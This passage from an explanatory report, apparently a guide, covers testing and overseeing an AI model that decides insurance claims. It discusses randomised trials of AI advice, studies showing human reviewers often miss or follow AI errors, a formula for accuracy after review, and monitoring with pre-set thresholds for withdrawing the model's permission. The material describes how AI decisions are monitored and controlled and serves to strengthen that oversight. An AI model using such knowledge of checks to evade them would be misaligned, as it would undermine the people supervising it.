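| Honest claims paid | 760 | 790 |
| Fraudulent claims paid | 40 | 30 |
| Claims refused | 200 | 180 |

The number of honest claims, H, is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Staff alone wrongly refused H − 760 honest claims, and staff with advice wrongly refused H − 790, which is 30 fewer whatever H is. Advice also prevented 10 fraudulent payments, so it prevented 40 errors per 1,000 claims. The insurer still doesn't know the total number of errors in either group.

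The calculation requires that the advice affect outcomes only through the decision. This would not hold if staff told customers what the model had recommended. The calculation also requires that advice on one claim not affect decisions on others. An employee who learns a useful rule from the model could apply it to claims without advice, which would make the advice seem less helpful than it is.

The trial can give only a range for how often the model would err if it acted alone. Suppose the model would pay 50 of the 200 claims that staff working alone refused. If all 50 are honest, the model would avoid 50 of the staff's errors. If all 50 are fraudulent, it would make 50 errors that the staff avoided. The range is narrower when the model and the staff agree more often.

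Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each person without a deposit or require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from age and criminal history. A decision counted as wrong if the judge released someone who was then arrested for a new offence, or required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for one.

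The judge followed the recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often when they were visible, but the error rate did not significantly improve. Always following the score would have led to more unnecessary bail orders, and so would always following Llama 3, now an old language model. If an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest, the data favour the judge over the score. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive.

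The study didn't separate familiar from unfamiliar cases. The insurer could run such a trial for each kind of claim, but 40 new-asset claims would leave only about 20 in each group. It could learn more by having specialists decide all 40 without advice, then judging their decisions and the model's against a careful expert review.

### Whether people catch the model's errors

Having a person approve each decision helps only if that person notices the model's errors. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people notice errors more often on cases unlike the model's training data. They trained one simple model to predict whether defendants would reoffend and another to predict whether they would break their release terms. They trained both only on defendants older than about 25, then tested them on younger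 ones too. A third model, trained on longer biographies, guessed people's professions from short ones.

On familiar cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was smaller, but people with help still did not significantly outperform the model. People followed fewer wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases in the two tasks about defendants, but not in the task about biographies. The gap also shrank partly because the models were less accurate on unfamiliar cases. In one of the tasks about defendants, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0% for the model and from 60.9% to 55.9% for people without help, where guessing would give 50%.

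A newer study varied how wrong the AI was. It used *joint activity testing*, a method for evaluating people and AI together, and had 450 nursing students and 12 nurses each judge ten intensive-care cases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), written by the method's developers, reports that participants did 53–67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96–120% worse with the most misleading ones. They misjudged cases that nurses without AI handled easily. Showing the relevant patient data next to a prediction made little difference, as Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) also reports. Averaging the results over all ten cases could have hidden the harm.

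Experts can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, but often left their own ratings unchanged.

The insurer can estimate how such reviewers would affect its results. If the model is right at rate a, and reviewers keep a share k of its right decisions and correct a share c of its wrong ones, then

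rate after review = a × k + (1 − a) × c.

Suppose reviewers act on every objection, so k is 90% and c is 44%. On the new kind of asset, the rate would rise from 15% to about 51%, far below the 95% assumed for specialists working alone. On car claims, it would fall from 92% to about 86%, because the reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected.

People are better at reviewing AI decisions in some tasks than in others. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who checked whether court cases met a list of requirements. The reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and with its help they generally did better than either people or the AI alone. A list of requirements may make errors easier to spot than a single overall recommendation, though the study did not test this.

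Expertise alone does not guarantee that people will judge AI advice well. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, novices followed wrong advice more than experienced tutors did, but the experienced tutors sometimes rejected good advice. In most conditions, people with AI were less accurate than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three randomised medical trials, where doctors with AI did not necessarily outperform the AI alone.

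The insurer should therefore test its reviewers on both right and wrong recommendations for each kind of claim. When the model refers a claim because its training data are thin, the specialist should decide before seeing the model's recommendation. Otherwise, a bad recommendation may influence the specialist who is supposed to protect the customer from it.

### Monitoring and withdrawing permission

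AI Frontiers points out that no test before deployment can cover every situation, so the insurer has to keep measuring after it allows the model to decide claims. Referred claims are the easiest to monitor because a person decides them anyway. But the insurer can't use them to find confident mistakes, such as the high-probability choices GPT-6.1 Sol made when no option was suitable.

The insurer should therefore have experts decide a random sample of the claims the model settled alone, without showing them the model's decisions. The sample should include refusals, because wrong refusals may otherwise never be discovered. If the insurer checks doubtful decisions more often than confident ones, it has to weight each group by its share of all the claims the model settled alone before calculating a rate.

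For every claim, the insurer should also record the model's version, its stated probability and the coverage band. It should send claims that fit no existing kind to a person and log them, and someone should read the log every week. Thirty claims for damaged drones are a new use case that needs its own test, though three may be an oddity.

The insurer should decide in advance which result will end the model's permission to decide claims, because otherwise the people who rely on the model will be tempted to explain away each bad month. Suppose experts check 100 random car claims each month, and the model loses permission if it gets 84 or fewer right. If its true rate is still 92%, it has about a 0.6% chance of losing permission in any given month. That chance rises to about 87% if the true rate has fallen to the threshold of 80%.

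The insurer should suspend the model's permission after events such as a new version of the model, a change to its instructions or a new law, without waiting for errors to appear. Specialists can independently settle the claims the model may not decide, while the model keeps making decisions on them that nobody acts on. For the new kind of asset, the insurer could let the model decide claims when it is confident, once it has passed the test of 29 correct decisions in a row on claims that nobody has used to improve it.
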